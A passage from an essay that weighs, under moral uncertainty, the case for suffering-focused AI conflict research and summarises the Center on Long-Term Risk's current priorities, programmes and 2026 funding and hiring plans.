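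Moral uncertainty could also justify the work, but not independently of suffering-focused ethics, because the argument still includes that view with a smaller weight. A person who gives the suffering-focused count a 10% chance of being right could average the two gains from conflict research and get 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.009, slightly more than the gain of 1 from alignment research. This average assumes that the two moral views measure value on the same scale, which many philosophers doubt.

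### What the Center on Long-Term Risk works on now

CLR's current priorities still reflect its concern with suffering. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposes to identify the properties of AI systems that make deliberately caused suffering more likely in a conflict, and then to measure those properties in current systems.

Besides its two main programmes, CLR planned to continue its work in 2026 on what it calls strategic readiness. In this work, CLR tries to determine when it can act on its research without accidentally making s-risks worse. It asked donors for $400,000 to meet its budget for the year.

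The programme on safe Pareto improvements has become more practical and now aims to make concrete requests of AI companies, such as keeping open the option of using these methods when this requires little sacrifice. CLR also wants to hand some of the theoretical work to AI assistants, though it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

None of these priorities concerns pricing software, automated trading or ways for governments to check each other's AI projects. The persona programme is the closest to what a donor without suffering-focused views might choose. CLR also planned to add the most researchers there in 2026, with one to three new posts, compared with one for strategic readiness.
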